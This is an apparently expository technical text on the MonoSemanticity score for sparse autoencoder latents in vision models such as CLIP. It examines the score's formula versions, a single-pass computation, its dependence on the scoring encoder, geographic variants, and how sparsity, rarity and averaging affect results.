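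That pulls the score of a neuron towards the average similarity of the whole dataset. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) note in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that a feature equally active on every image scores exactly the mean similarity of all pairs. This baseline depends on the images and the scoring encoder. It is 0.262 for their satellite images, which were embedded with a model called SatCLIP. A score of 0.26 there means that a feature's images are no more alike than random ones, but with an encoder whose baseline is near 0, the same score would indicate some real resemblance.

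A few latents have no usable score. If a latent fires on only one image in the dataset, every pair of images has a weight of 0, so the fraction is undefined. Benson and colleagues leave out any feature active on fewer than 20 samples.

The code repository for *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* includes data for checking new measures against MS. It contains 1,000 pairs of features with their scores under both DINOv2 and CLIP, and each feature's activations on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The sixteen top images it lists for each feature come from ImageNet's training set, so they are not the images for which it supplies activations.

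### Two versions of the formula

The formula above, which divides by the total weight of the pairs, is the one that Pach and colleagues published in the NeurIPS proceedings. An earlier preprint of the same paper divides by the number of pairs instead:

MS = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σₙ Σₘ≠ₙ rₙₘ sₙₘ

This sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, and so does N(N − 1). In the four-image example it gives 2 × 0.738/12, or 0.12, for the koala latent and 2 × 0.178/12, or 0.03, for the mixed one. The ranking is the same because the two latents have the same set of activations. In general, though, dividing by the number of pairs gives the published score times the average weight of a pair, which is tiny for any feature that seldom fires.

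The preprint's formula would mostly measure how often a feature fires. In the best possible case, a detector of one ImageNet class fires at full strength on all 50 validation images of the class and on nothing else, and the 50 images have identical embeddings. Then 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs each contribute 1, and dividing by N(N − 1), which is about 2.5 billion, gives a score of about 0.000001. A vague latent that fires at full strength on 5,000 images with an average similarity of only 0.1 would score 0.001, a thousand times more.

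The scores that Pach and colleagues report cannot have come from the preprint's formula. Their highest scores for SAE latents on CLIP range from 0.57 to 1.00. With twenty active latents per image, an average latent in the widest SAE on CLIP's last layer fires on only about 20 of 50,000 images. To reach even 0.57 under that formula, a latent would have to fire strongly on most of the dataset, and the images would have to be very similar. The top scores for the BatchTopK SAEs are also identical in the preprint and the proceedings, which suggests that the correction changed the printed formula but not the calculation.

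Two later papers support this reading. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a pairwise algorithm that divides by the total weight and credits it to Pach and colleagues. Benson and colleagues use the same formula and say they took it from the released code. Scores computed with the preprint's formula are not comparable with any of these.

### Avoiding the pairs

A dataset of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion pairs, and the time needed to go through them one by one grows with the square of the number of images. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show that a single pass over the images gives the same score without comparing any pairs.

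Let hₙ be the embedding of image n, scaled to length 1, so that the cosine similarity of two images is simply the dot product hₙ · hₘ. For each feature, the algorithm keeps three running totals:

u = Σₙ ãₙ  (the sum of the activations)
v = Σₙ ãₙ²  (the sum of their squares)
w = Σₙ ãₙ hₙ  (the sum of the embeddings, each multiplied by its activation)

The squared length of w is the dot product of w with itself. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every ordered pair of images, including each image with itself. An image paired with itself contributes ãₙ², because hₙ · hₙ = 1, and these terms add up to v. Every other pair appears twice. Therefore

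‖w‖² = v + 2 Σₙ<ₘ ãₙ ãₘ sₙₘ

The sum on the right is the numerator of MS. Squaring u works in the same way, except that there are no embeddings:

u² = v + 2 Σₙ<ₘ ãₙ ãₘ

Here the sum is the denominator. Solving both equations for their sums and dividing one by the other gives

MS = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

For the koala latent in the example, u is 1.9 and v is 1 + 0.64 + 0.01 = 1.65. The stated similarities give a ‖w‖² of 3.126. The score is (3.126 − 1.65)/(3.61 − 1.65) = 1.476/1.96, again about 0.75.

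Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues timed both versions on 50,000 images using the same graphics processor. The pairwise version took 18.8 minutes and the single pass took 0.9 seconds, which is about 1,200 times faster. Both give the same score because the single pass is an exact rearrangement of the pairwise calculation. The speed makes it practical to score every latent of many large SAEs, and they also use the single pass to reward high scores during training.

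In the rearranged formula, w divided by u is the average embedding of the feature's images, weighted by activation. When many images share the weight, v is small compared with u², and MS is close to the squared length of this average. Since each embedding has length 1, the average also has length 1 if they all point the same way, and is shorter if they point in different directions and partly cancel. MS therefore measures how far a feature's images spread around a single average direction, but not the shape of the spread. Suppose a feature fires equally on two groups of images, with a similarity of 1 inside each group and 0 between them. Its score is about 0.5, the same as for a feature whose images all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another. The clusters in PURE could distinguish these two features.

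### Matching a feature to words

CLIP's text encoder allows a different kind of score, which compares a feature with a word. CLIP-Dissect uses this kind of score to label neurons. The user supplies a list of concepts and a set of images, which CLIP embeds with its text and image encoders. Each concept's similarities to all the images form its profile, and a neuron's activations on the same images form the neuron's profile. CLIP-Dissect labels the neuron with the concept whose profile best matches the neuron's.

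*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) uses the strength of this best match as an interpretability score for SAE latents. Suppose the word "koala" has similarities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.16 and 0.14 with images A to D. For simplicity, we measure the match with ordinary correlation. The koala latent's activations of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0 have a correlation of almost 1 with these similarities, while the mixed latent's activations of 1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0 have a correlation of 0.31.

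MS also separates these two latents, but the two scores differ on broader features. A latent that fires on every animal gets a low MS, but it could still match the word "animal" well if CLIP places pictures of all sorts of animals closer to that word than it places other pictures. The match depends on how close the images are to the word, not on how much they resemble one another. The same might be true of the CLIP feature that seems to respond to strong emotion, if the list included a suitable term.

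Matching a feature to a word can also take into account the images that don't activate the feature. If a latent activates on ten koala images but not on forty other koala images, its activations are low on many images where the profile for "koala" is high. How much this lowers the word-match score depends on the function used to compare the profiles, but MS doesn't account for these missed images.

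However, the score again depends on a list of concepts, as Network Dissection did. Kulkarni and colleagues scored 65,536 latents of an SAE on CLIP, using the 1,197 concepts from the Broden dataset. A longer list gives more features a chance of a good match, but it can also lower the share of concepts that serve as the label of at least one latent. That share was 96.3% for Broden and 28.0% for a list of 20,000 common English words. Kulkarni and colleagues interpret low coverage as a sign that the SAE fails to represent many concepts, but some of the drop may occur because each latent receives only one label. If "sofa" and "couch" are both on the list and one of them always fits slightly better, the other will count as missing.

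The same caution applies to the division of latents into high and low interpretability. About 39% fall into the high group, but the threshold is the average score of the SAE's own latents. A better SAE would have a higher average, and a similar share of its latents could still fall below it.

Kulkarni and colleagues chose CLIP-Dissect partly because they considered existing measures of interpretability, including monosemanticity scores, too subjective or too resource-intensive to apply at scale. The single-pass formula has since largely resolved the problem of scale for MS.

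## How much do the findings depend on the encoder that judges?

CLIP and DINOv2 rate different images as similar, so a latent that looks coherent under CLIP can look mixed under DINOv2. The experiment that introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS) applied both encoders to the same latents, so its results help show how much the choice of encoder matters.

### SAE latents and the original neurons

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* studies a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Pach and colleagues ran ImageNet photographs through it and collected activation vectors after layers 11, 17, 22 and 23, and after the final projection that produces CLIP's embedding. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at six expansion factors on the vectors from each of these five points. They then computed MS for every latent and every original neuron, using images that were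 not in the SAEs' training data.

Pach and colleagues' main finding is that SAE latents are far more monosemantic than neurons. With DINOv2 as the scoring encoder, the best neuron in every layer scores 0.01, while the best latent in each of the sixty SAEs scores at least 0.57. Even in a Matryoshka SAE with no more latents than the last layer has neurons, about 90% of the latents score above the neurons. They conclude that sparse reconstruction separates concepts even when the SAE doesn't have more latents than the layer has neurons.

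Average scores are much lower than the best ones. Neurons in the last layer average 0.0135, and the latents of a BatchTopK SAE with an expansion factor of 4 average 0.19. Pach and colleagues show examples of latents that score 0.9, which fire on close-ups of koalas and on hockey, but these are not typical. The standard deviation of the latents' scores is 0.17, so a latent one standard deviation below the average scores about 0.02, only slightly above the average for neurons.

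### The same latents under CLIP

The first version of the preprint used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, as the scoring encoder. The later version uses DINOv2 for its main results and gives scores under CLIP ViT-B in an appendix. Under CLIP, the same last-layer neurons average 0.48 and the same latents 0.61.

The improvement is therefore about 14-fold under DINOv2 and 1.3-fold under CLIP. Neither ratio means much, because a neuron whose images don't resemble each other scores at the encoder's baseline similarity rather than at 0. This baseline is close to 0 for DINOv2 and close to 0.5 for CLIP. The original neurons give some weight to nearly every image, so they score almost exactly at the baseline, and their average score can serve as an estimate of it.

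One way to put the two encoders on a common scale is to subtract the baseline and divide by the largest improvement possible:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Statisticians use the same correction to turn the raw agreement between two raters into Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. A simple model of the embeddings shows why it suits cosine similarity. Suppose every embedding h has length 1 and consists of a part that all images share and a part that varies:

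h = √b · u + √(1 − b) · g

Here u is a fixed direction of length 1, and g is a direction of length 1, at right angles to u, that differs from image to image. The cosine similarity of two images is then

s = b + (1 − b)(g₁ · g₂)

If the varying parts of random images have an average similarity of 0, the baseline is b. Solving for g₁ · g₂ gives (s − b)/(1 − b), so the rescaled score is the similarity of the varying parts. Two images whose varying parts have a similarity of 0.2 get a cosine similarity of 0.58 when b is 0.48, but only 0.21 when b is 0.0135. Real embeddings fit this model only roughly.

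On the rescaled measure, the last-layer latents score about 0.25 under CLIP and 0.18 under DINOv2. Pach and colleagues do not report rescaled scores, so those in the table are calculated from their averages for BatchTopK SAEs with an expansion factor of 4, using the neurons' average as the baseline.

| Layer | Neurons (CLIP) | Latents (CLIP) | Rescaled (CLIP) | Neurons (DINOv2) | Latents (DINOv2) | Rescaled (DINOv2) |
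|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.484 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.0135 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 17 | 0.484 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.0135 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 22 | 0.482 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.0135 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 23 | 0.481 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.0135 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Last | 0.481 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.0135 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Changing the encoder doesn't change the direction of the main finding. In all sixty SAEs, the latents' average score is higher than the neurons' under both CLIP and DINOv2. Latents from the late layers also score higher than those from layer 11 under both encoders. On the last layer, the average under both is highest at a moderate width, with an expansion factor of about 4, and lower at 64.

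The size of the gain depends on the encoder. Under DINOv2 the raw difference between latents and neurons in the last layer is larger than under CLIP (0.18 against 0.13), but after rescaling it is smaller. Which encoder shows the larger rescaled gain is uncertain, because a high baseline makes the result sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If CLIP's baseline were 0.52 instead of 0.48, its rescaled score would fall from 0.25 to 0.19, almost level with DINOv2. The effect of depth also depends on the encoder. After rescaling, latents from layer 22 score about three times as high as those from layer 11 under CLIP, and about seven times as high under DINOv2.

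The paper also claims that Matryoshka SAEs achieve better MS overall than BatchTopK SAEs. On the last layer, Matryoshka latents have the higher average under DINOv2 at five of the six widths and tie at the sixth, to two decimal places. Under CLIP, they have the higher average at only two widths, tie at three, and have the lower average at an expansion factor of 64. At that width, BatchTopK latents have the higher CLIP-scored average in all five layers. A researcher choosing between the two designs for a very wide SAE could decide differently depending on the scoring encoder, though the differences are small compared with the spread among latents.

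Comparing raw scores across papers is the least safe use of MS. Under CLIP, the original neurons score 0.48, which is the baseline. Benson and colleagues report averages of 0.46 to 0.47 for trained SAE latents on their satellite data, where the baseline is 0.262. The images for their latents clearly resemble one another more than random images do, yet the latents have lower raw scores than neurons whose images show no such resemblance.

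### Anisotropy

CLIP's high baseline results from anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's embeddings to point in similar directions. In the simple model above, a strongly anisotropic encoder has a large shared part u, which raises the similarity of every pair of images, however little they have in common.

Filus and Pokuciński measured anisotropy on Mini-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 100 classes. The mean cosine similarity of image pairs was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 (which connects an image encoder to a language model) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). This mean is close to the squared length of the average embedding, so the average embedding has a length of about 0.72 for CLIP and 0.26 for DINOv3. A length of 1 would mean that all the embeddings were identical.

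They also computed the share of the embeddings' variance that lies along the most variable direction. It was 7% for CLIP, 5% for BLIP2 and 2% for DINOv3, the same ranking as before. Even in CLIP, then, most of the variance is spread over many directions. The three encoders differ more in how far all their embeddings are shifted in the same direction.

MS followed the same order, with CLIP highest, BLIP2 in the middle and DINOv3 lowest. Filus and Pokuciński interpret this as inflation, in which a more anisotropic encoder raises the score without a matching rise in monosemanticity. But when they compare SAEs across the three models, each model supplies the embeddings for scoring its own SAE, so the SAE and the scoring encoder change together. CLIP's scores might be highest because CLIP is anisotropic, because its SAE has more coherent latents, or both.

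Pach and colleagues held the SAE fixed and changed the scoring encoder. The same latents average 0.61 under CLIP and 0.19 under DINOv2, so changing the encoder is enough to produce a gap of this kind. This doesn't rule out real differences between the three models in the other experiment. Filus and Pokuciński also designed a score that uses no scoring encoder, and the models score closer together on it.

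A component that is the same in every image embedding cannot change how latents rank under one encoder. It raises low scores more than high ones, which only narrows the gaps between them. Anisotropy is therefore mainly a problem when someone reads a raw score as an absolute quantity or compares scores from different encoders. Filus and Pokuciński, for example, describe latents in the SAE trained on CLIP that have fairly high MS even though their images are visibly mixed.

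Correcting for anisotropy would not remove every misleading score. One latent in their DINOv3 SAE has top images that mix animals, textures, boats and food. Its MS is about 0.3, well above DINOv3's baseline of 0.07 and higher than that of a latent whose images mix only islands and musical instruments. The high score must come either from which images DINOv3 places close together or from the less active images, which affect MS but do not appear among the top nine.

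### Differences that CLIP misses

When an encoder gives nearly the same embedding to two pictures that people can easily tell apart, MS cannot show that a latent mixes them. Researchers have documented that CLIP does this with pictures that differ in orientation, written text or the arrangement of objects.

The 2024 study *Eyes Wide Shut?* reported images of left-facing and right-facing dogs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. Suppose one latent fires only on left-facing dogs, another fires equally on dogs facing either way, and all their images behave like the study's pairs. Half of the second latent's pairs then show dogs facing opposite ways. CLIP gives those pairs a similarity of at least 0.95, so the second latent's score can be at most 0.025 lower than the first's. If DINOv2 gave same-facing dogs a similarity of 0.9, the second latent's score under DINOv2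 would be at least 0.15 lower.

These cases are extreme because the study searched for disagreements between the two encoders. They show that CLIP can miss such a difference completely, but not how often this affects the latents of an ordinary SAE.

Written text in images causes a different kind of error. Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a handwritten note reading "iPod" could make CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. Because CLIP tends to group images that contain the same writing, a latent that fires on shopfronts, book covers and food packets bearing one word could get a high score. Someone who counts the word as the concept would accept that score. But if a latent fires on both real iPods and the labelled apple, CLIP would also tend to rate those images as similar, so the latent could score well even though the model has mistaken the apple for an iPod.

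CLIP also has difficulty connecting properties to the right objects. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni, 2025) used heatmaps to show which regions of a picture contributed most to CLIP ViT-L/14's match with a phrase. For a picture of a red square and a green circle, the heatmap for "a green circle" centred on the circle. The heatmap for "a green square", which fits nothing in the picture, highlighted both shapes. In another picture, the heatmap for "a dog" highlighted the dog's face and paws, but for "a dog behind a pot" the highlighting was scattered across the dog, the pot and the background.

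These heatmaps are suggestive, but they cover very few pictures and depend on CLIP's text encoder as well as its image encoder. MS uses only image embeddings, so its scores would be unaffected if the text encoder is what loses the connection between "green" and "square".

In a second experiment, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues examined image embeddings directly. They drew 500 simple pictures, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. They found the centre of the embeddings for each of these sixteen properties, then measured how far apart the centres were for each pair of properties and how often an embedding lay nearest to the wrong centre. The pairs that were hardest to separate also scored higher on the paper's measure of superposition in CLIP's neurons, which the researchers took as a sign that neurons responding to several properties lead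 to confusion between those properties.

They call this correlation weak, and the measure behind it makes it even weaker as evidence. The measure adds each neuron's preference for one property to its preference for the other. A neuron that responds only to red therefore contributes as much to the total for "red and square" as one that responds equally to red and to squares, so the total can be high even if no single neuron mixes the two. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that CLIP separates certain simple properties poorly, but little support for the proposed cause.

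CLIP does much better with kinds of objects. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues plotted its embeddings of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, most classes formed separate clusters, with some overlap among animals such as dogs, cats, horses and deer. CLIP therefore seems more trustworthy for judging whether a latent fires only on aeroplanes than for judging whether it fires only on green squares.

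All of this evidence concerns OpenAI's CLIP models, and the 2025 experiments used one that was more than three years old. The findings apply directly to MS because Pach and colleagues use models from the same family, but newer encoders may have different weaknesses.

### When the model and the scoring encoder are related

Such weaknesses matter more when the model under study shares them. ViT-L/14 and the smaller CLIP model that scores it both learned from image–text pairs with the same objective. If captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, this training does little to make either model encode it.

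The scoring encoder is most likely to share the errors of the model under study when the two had similar training. Suppose the larger model under study and the smaller scoring model both give nearly identical embeddings to left-facing and right-facing dogs. An SAE trained on the larger model's embeddings then has almost no information for separating the two, so its dog latents will mix them. The smaller model's score won't reflect the mixing, because that model also places these pictures together. Scoring with DINOv2 would be more likely to lower the score, because DINOv2 learned to separate images by different criteria.

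Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the score is for. A researcher who wants to know which images CLIP treats as the same could reasonably prefer a related encoder, because it judges similarity more as CLIP does. But most people who call a latent monosemantic mean that a person would recognise one concept in it. For that purpose, a related encoder can score a latent too highly, because it may group the same unrelated images that CLIP does.

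The problem is worse when a model scores an SAE trained on its own embeddings, as in the comparison by Filus and Pokuciński. An SAE rebuilds each embedding by adding the directions of its active latents, so two images that activate the same latent must share a piece of their embeddings. If that piece has length 0.5 in two embeddings of length 1, and the remaining parts have nothing in common, their cosine similarity is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whatever the images show.

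The similarity that comes from this construction depends on how many latents are active. If K latents contribute equally, at right angles to one another, each accounts for 1/K of the squared length of the embedding. Sharing one of them then adds 0.1 to the cosine similarity when K is 10, but less than 0.02 when K is 64. This calculation is rough, because real latents contribute unequally and their directions overlap, but it means that when a model scores its own SAE, a stricter sparsity limit may raise MS without making the latents easier to understand.

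A different encoder from the same family avoids this circularity because its embeddings have separate coordinates, but it may still give higher scores to SAEs trained on related models. Results from Pach and colleagues allow a partial check, because they also trained SAEs on SigLIP, another image–text model, and scored them with CLIP. On the last layer, with an expansion factor of 4, the BatchTopK latents from SigLIP average 0.62, against 0.61 for those from CLIP. This comparison shows no bias towards CLIP's own family, but it would not reveal a bias towards all models trained with language, because SigLIP also learned from images and captions.

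The scores by layer fit such a preference. Relative to the baseline, CLIP's latents look more coherent under CLIP than under DINOv2 in every layer, and the ratio is largest in layer 11. But differences in the geometry of the two embedding spaces could produce the same pattern, because rescaling corrects only for the baseline.

A better test would be to train SAEs on both CLIP and DINOv2 and score each SAE with both encoders. If CLIP latents scored higher than DINOv2 latents under CLIP but lower under DINOv2, similarity between the scoring encoder and the scored model would be the natural explanation. Pach and colleagues used CLIP to score two models but DINOv2 to score only one, so their results don't allow this comparison.

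### Scoring the same features by place

With satellite data, researchers can replace the encoder with a measure that uses no neural network. They can compare two features by how similar the places that activate them look, or by how close together those places are.

*What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) applies both ideas to location encoders, networks that turn a geographic position into a vector. These networks take no images as input, so the visual score requires images taken at the positions that activate each latent. The study trained BatchTopK SAEs on three encoders, SatCLIP, Climplicit and GeoCLIP. Latents from SatCLIP and Climplicit scored higher than those from GeoCLIP on both visual and geographic monosemanticity.

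The scores also depended on which locations were in the training data and what kind of imagery the researchers used for evaluation. Latents were more specific to local regions when evaluated with ordinary photographs from the Geo-YFCC dataset. A visual score for a place therefore depends on the choice of image as well as the encoder. A street photograph and a satellite image of the same location have little in common, but either could reasonably represent the place.

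The geographic score, GeoMS, has the same formula as MS but a different similarity. For two places a distance d apart, it is

s = exp(−d / 500 km)

Two measurements have a similarity of 1 if they are at the same place, 0.82 if they are 100 km apart, 0.37 at 500 km, and about 0.02 at 2,000 km. A latent gets a high GeoMS if it fires within one region, whatever the land there looks like.

Benson and colleagues computed both scores for SAEs trained on AlphaEarth and Tessera, two sets of embeddings that describe each 10-metre pixel of the Earth's surface. They averaged each latent's activation over patches 640 metres wide. For MS, they embedded satellite images of the patches with SatCLIP's image encoder. They also trained an SAE whose decoder directions stayed at random values throughout, so that only its encoder could learn. The averages for AlphaEarth are:

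| Features | GeoMS | MS |
|---|---|---|
| Equally active everywhere (baseline) | 0.008 | 0.262 |
| Original embedding entries | 0.009 | 0.265 |
| SAE with random decoder directions | 0.102 | 0.437 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 0.125 | 0.472 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.140 | 0.465 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.134 | 0.463 |

As in the CLIP experiments, the original entries score at the baseline under both measures and the SAE latents score well above it. The size of the gain again depends on the measure. For the BatchTopK SAE, the average is more than 17 times the baseline under GeoMS and about 1.8 times under MS. The order reverses after rescaling, where the values, again calculated from the published averages, are about 0.13 for GeoMS and 0.28 for MS.

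The ranking of the three trained SAEs changes too. The one with a sparsity penalty has the highest MS and the lowest GeoMS. The differences in MS are too small to rely on, since three further BatchTopK SAEs trained from different random starting points varied by about as much. The gap in GeoMS is several times larger than that variation. However, Benson and colleagues computed the two scores on different samples of patches, so requiring at least 20 active samples per feature may exclude different features from each average.

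The SAE with random directions learned none of its dictionary from the data, but it achieves 69–81% of the trained SAEs' improvement over the baseline on GeoMS and 83–87% on MS. On Tessera, the shares are lower, at 50–63% for GeoMS and 64–66% for MS. Much of the improvement on both scores therefore comes from having only a few features active at a time. Benson and colleagues recommend reporting both the baseline and a random-decoder SAE alongside these scores. The comparison of SAE latents with CLIP's neurons does not show how much of the latents' gain a random decoder would also achieve.

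GeoMS avoids the learned weaknesses of an image encoder, and anyone can see what it treats as similar. But its distance scale still reflects a choice about what should count as one concept. With a scale of 2,000 km instead of 500 km, two places 1,000 km apart would have a similarity of 0.61 rather than 0.14, and scores would rise most for latents that cover a large region.

A concept found on several continents is at a disadvantage under any such scale. Benson and colleagues describe a trained latent that fires on dry savanna and shrubland in many parts of the world. The closest match in the SAE with random directions fires in the Sahel but not on the savannas of southern Africa, South America and Australia. They do not give separate scores for these two latents, but the one confined to the Sahel should score higher under GeoMS, because the places where it fires are closer together. MS would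 not penalise the trained latent for firing on several continents, provided that SatCLIP gives their savannas similar embeddings.

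## How do weighting, rarity and averaging change the score?

Even with a single scoring encoder, two features with the same top-activating images can score 0.80 and 0.01 because they differ in how strongly they fire on all the other images. The MonoSemanticity score (MS) is also erratic for latents that fire on very few images. Whether wider SAEs appear better depends on how one summarises thousands of scores.

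### Features that fire on everything

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, ten of which show koalas. Two koala pictures have a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. One feature has a rescaled activation of 1 on the koalas and 0 on everything else. Only the 45 koala pairs have any weight, so it scores 0.80. A second feature has an activation of 1 on the koalas and 0.5 on everything else. Its ten top-activating images are the same ten koalas, but almost all of its weight lies elsewhere:

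| Pairs | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two koalas | 45 | 1 | 45 | 36 |
| A koala and something else | 9,900 | 0.5 | 4,950 | 49.5 |
| Two other images | 489,555 | 0.25 | 122,389 | 1,223.9 |
| All | 499,500 | | 127,384 | 1,309.4 |

Its score is 1,309.4/127,384, or 0.010, which is also the average similarity of the whole dataset. A much weaker background lowers the score nearly as much, because the other pairs outnumber the koala pairs by about 11,000 to 1. With a background of 0.1 the score is 0.016, and with a background of 0.01 it is still only 0.19.

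CLIP's original neurons behave like the second feature. In Pach and colleagues' tables with DINOv2 as the scoring encoder, neurons average 0.0135 in every layer, with a standard deviation of 0.0002 to 0.0004 within each layer. Such uniform scores contain almost no information about a neuron's top images. Suppose a neuron had an activation of 0.5 on most of the 50,000 validation images and 1 on the 50 images of one class, and those 50 had a similarity of 0.8 to one another. The 1,225 pairs within the class would raise its score by about 0.000003, far less than the ordinary variation between neurons. A neuron whose top images all belong to one class would therefore score about the same as one whose top images are unrelated. The evidence that CLIP has a neuron for both cellphones and rulers comes from looking at that neuron's top images, and its low score adds little.

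### How much of the SAE's advantage is sparsity?

An SAE latent is off on most images, so it avoids this problem whatever it has learned. The satellite experiments by Benson and colleagues help to separate the effect of sparsity from that of better-chosen directions. Their SAE with random decoder directions achieved most of the trained SAEs' improvement in MS. They also scored principal component analysis and independent component analysis, two standard methods that find new directions without making the activations sparse. Both averaged 0.262, exactly the baseline, so on that data better-chosen directions did not improve the score without sparsity.

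A similar control for CLIP would be to make the neurons sparse. In an SAE as wide as CLIP's last layer, with 20 of 768 latents active per image, an average latent fires on 2.6% of the images. The control would keep the strongest 2.6% of each neuron's activations, set the rest to 0 and compute MS again. The neurons originally score 0.0135, while the SAE averages 0.12 to 0.16. If the sparse neurons rose to 0.10, sparsity would explain most of that difference. If they stayed close to 0.0135, the difference would come from the SAE's learned directions. In the koala example, keeping the top 1% of activations raises the second feature's score from 0.010 to 0.80.

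A defender of MS can reply that dense features deserve their low scores. If a feature is active on every image, a researcher learns very little from a reading of 0.6, and changing the feature alters the model's behaviour on every input. The strict definition from the toy models supports this reply, because it also gives low scores to neurons that respond to many features. A neuron that responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.5 to each of 511 others has a ratio of 1/256.5, or about 0.004.

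This reply is persuasive if an activation of 0.5 means that the feature is contributing. It is weaker for neurons in the residual stream, where 0.5 is the midpoint of the neuron's range and could be its normal resting level. A single image with an extremely negative activation is enough to push all the other activations closer to 1. The same neuron might appear to respond clearly to koalas if activation were measured from its resting level.

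### Latents that fire on a few images

Very sparse latents have the opposite problem. With 50,000 images and 20 active latents per image, an SAE produces a million activations. That averages about 1,300 per latent for an SAE with 768 latents, and about 20 per latent for one with 49,152. The table shows these averages next to the scores that Pach and colleagues report for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's last layer, with DINOv2 as the scoring encoder.

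| Expansion factor | Latents | Images per latent | Mean MS | Best MS | Worst MS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 1,302 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 651 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 326 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 163 | 0.22 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 81 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 20 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

As the SAEs get wider, the best score rises and the worst score falls. Chance alone would push them apart, because an average over few pairs varies more than an average over many. Suppose the similarities of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a latent fires equally strongly on images picked at random. The standard deviation of its score is then about 0.0001 with 1,300 images (about 850,000 pairs), about 0.007 with 20 images (190 pairs), and 0.1 with two images (one pair). A wider SAE also has more latents, so at least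 one extreme score is more likely. Benson and colleagues therefore treat maximum scores as comparable only between SAEs of equal width.

When a latent fires on exactly two images, only one pair has any weight. That weight cancels, so MS equals the similarity of the two images, even if the latent barely fires on one of them. Two near-duplicate photographs therefore give a score of 1.00. Such pairs are the most likely explanation for the best scores in the widest SAEs, which round to 1.00 in all five layers and for both types of SAE. Different photographs of the same subject are rarely that similar, and even the latent for close-ups of koalas scores only 0.9.

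At the low end, the single-pass formula makes it possible to prove that few images are responsible. It gives MS as (‖w‖² − v)/(u² − v), where u is the sum of the activations and v is the sum of their squares. Since the squared length ‖w‖² cannot be negative,

MS ≥ −v / (u² − v) = −1 / (n* − 1),  where n* = u² / v

Survey statisticians call n* the effective sample size. For a latent that fires on ten images, n* is 10 if the activations are equally strong and lower if they are not. In the example with 1,000 images, n* is 10 for the first koala feature and about 990 for the second. A score of −0.12 is possible only if n* is below 10. The worst latents in the widest SAE may be mixed, but their scores are this extreme because they fire on only a handful of images.

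Because of these problems, Benson and colleagues do not score features active on fewer than 20 samples. This rule removes the least stable scores, but it also changes which features are averaged. On one set of satellite patches, it kept between 464 and 1,022 of the 1,024 features in the trained SAEs, and between 878 and 893 in the SAEs with random directions. It would probably remove more than half of the latents in the widest CLIP SAEs, because the average latent fires on only about 20 images and a few very active latents raise that average.

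A larger set of images would be a better solution. When Pach and colleagues looked for top images in ImageNet's training set, which is about 26 times the size of the validation set, only 10 of the 12,288 latents in an SAE with an expansion factor of 16 fired on fewer than 16 images. But the SAEs were trained on those images, so scoring the SAEs on unseen images would require another large collection.

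### Best, average and total

As the expansion factor increases from 4 to 64, the best latent's score in the table rises from 0.89 to 1.00, but the mean score across latents falls from 0.23 to 0.13. Pach and colleagues report both trends, but their summary that wider SAEs yield higher scores refers to the best latents.

The maximum MS is a poor way to compare SAEs because it depends on a single latent. On satellite data from AlphaEarth, Benson and colleagues found that the mean MS separated trained SAEs from those with random decoder directions, but the maximum did not do so reliably. The maximum was about 0.80 for the random ones and 0.81 for the SAE with a sparsity penalty, a difference within the variation between random starting points.

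If the goal is to have as many good latents as possible, one can count those that score above a threshold. An expansion factor of 64 gives sixteen times as many latents as a factor of 4, so the count rises unless the share above the threshold falls to a sixteenth or less of what it was at 4. Pach and colleagues find that the count keeps rising with width. The extra high-scoring latents are only useful if they represent different things, so Pach and colleagues compared the sixteen top images of every pair of latents in an SAE with an expansion factor of 16. Only 16,000 of about 75 million pairs shared any image, and only 20 pairs had an overlap of more than half (the number of shared images divided by the number in either set). This rules out a large number of exact copies, but several latents could still represent koalas, because ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs of each class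 and two koala latents could easily have different top sixteens.

There is also more than one way to average scores across latents. Suppose an SAE has 90 latents that each fire on 10 images and score 0.6, and 10 latents that each fire on 1,000 images and score 0.1. The ordinary mean is 0.55, but the mean weighted by how often each latent fires is 0.14. A researcher who looks at the active latents in a random image will mostly see the low-scoring latents.

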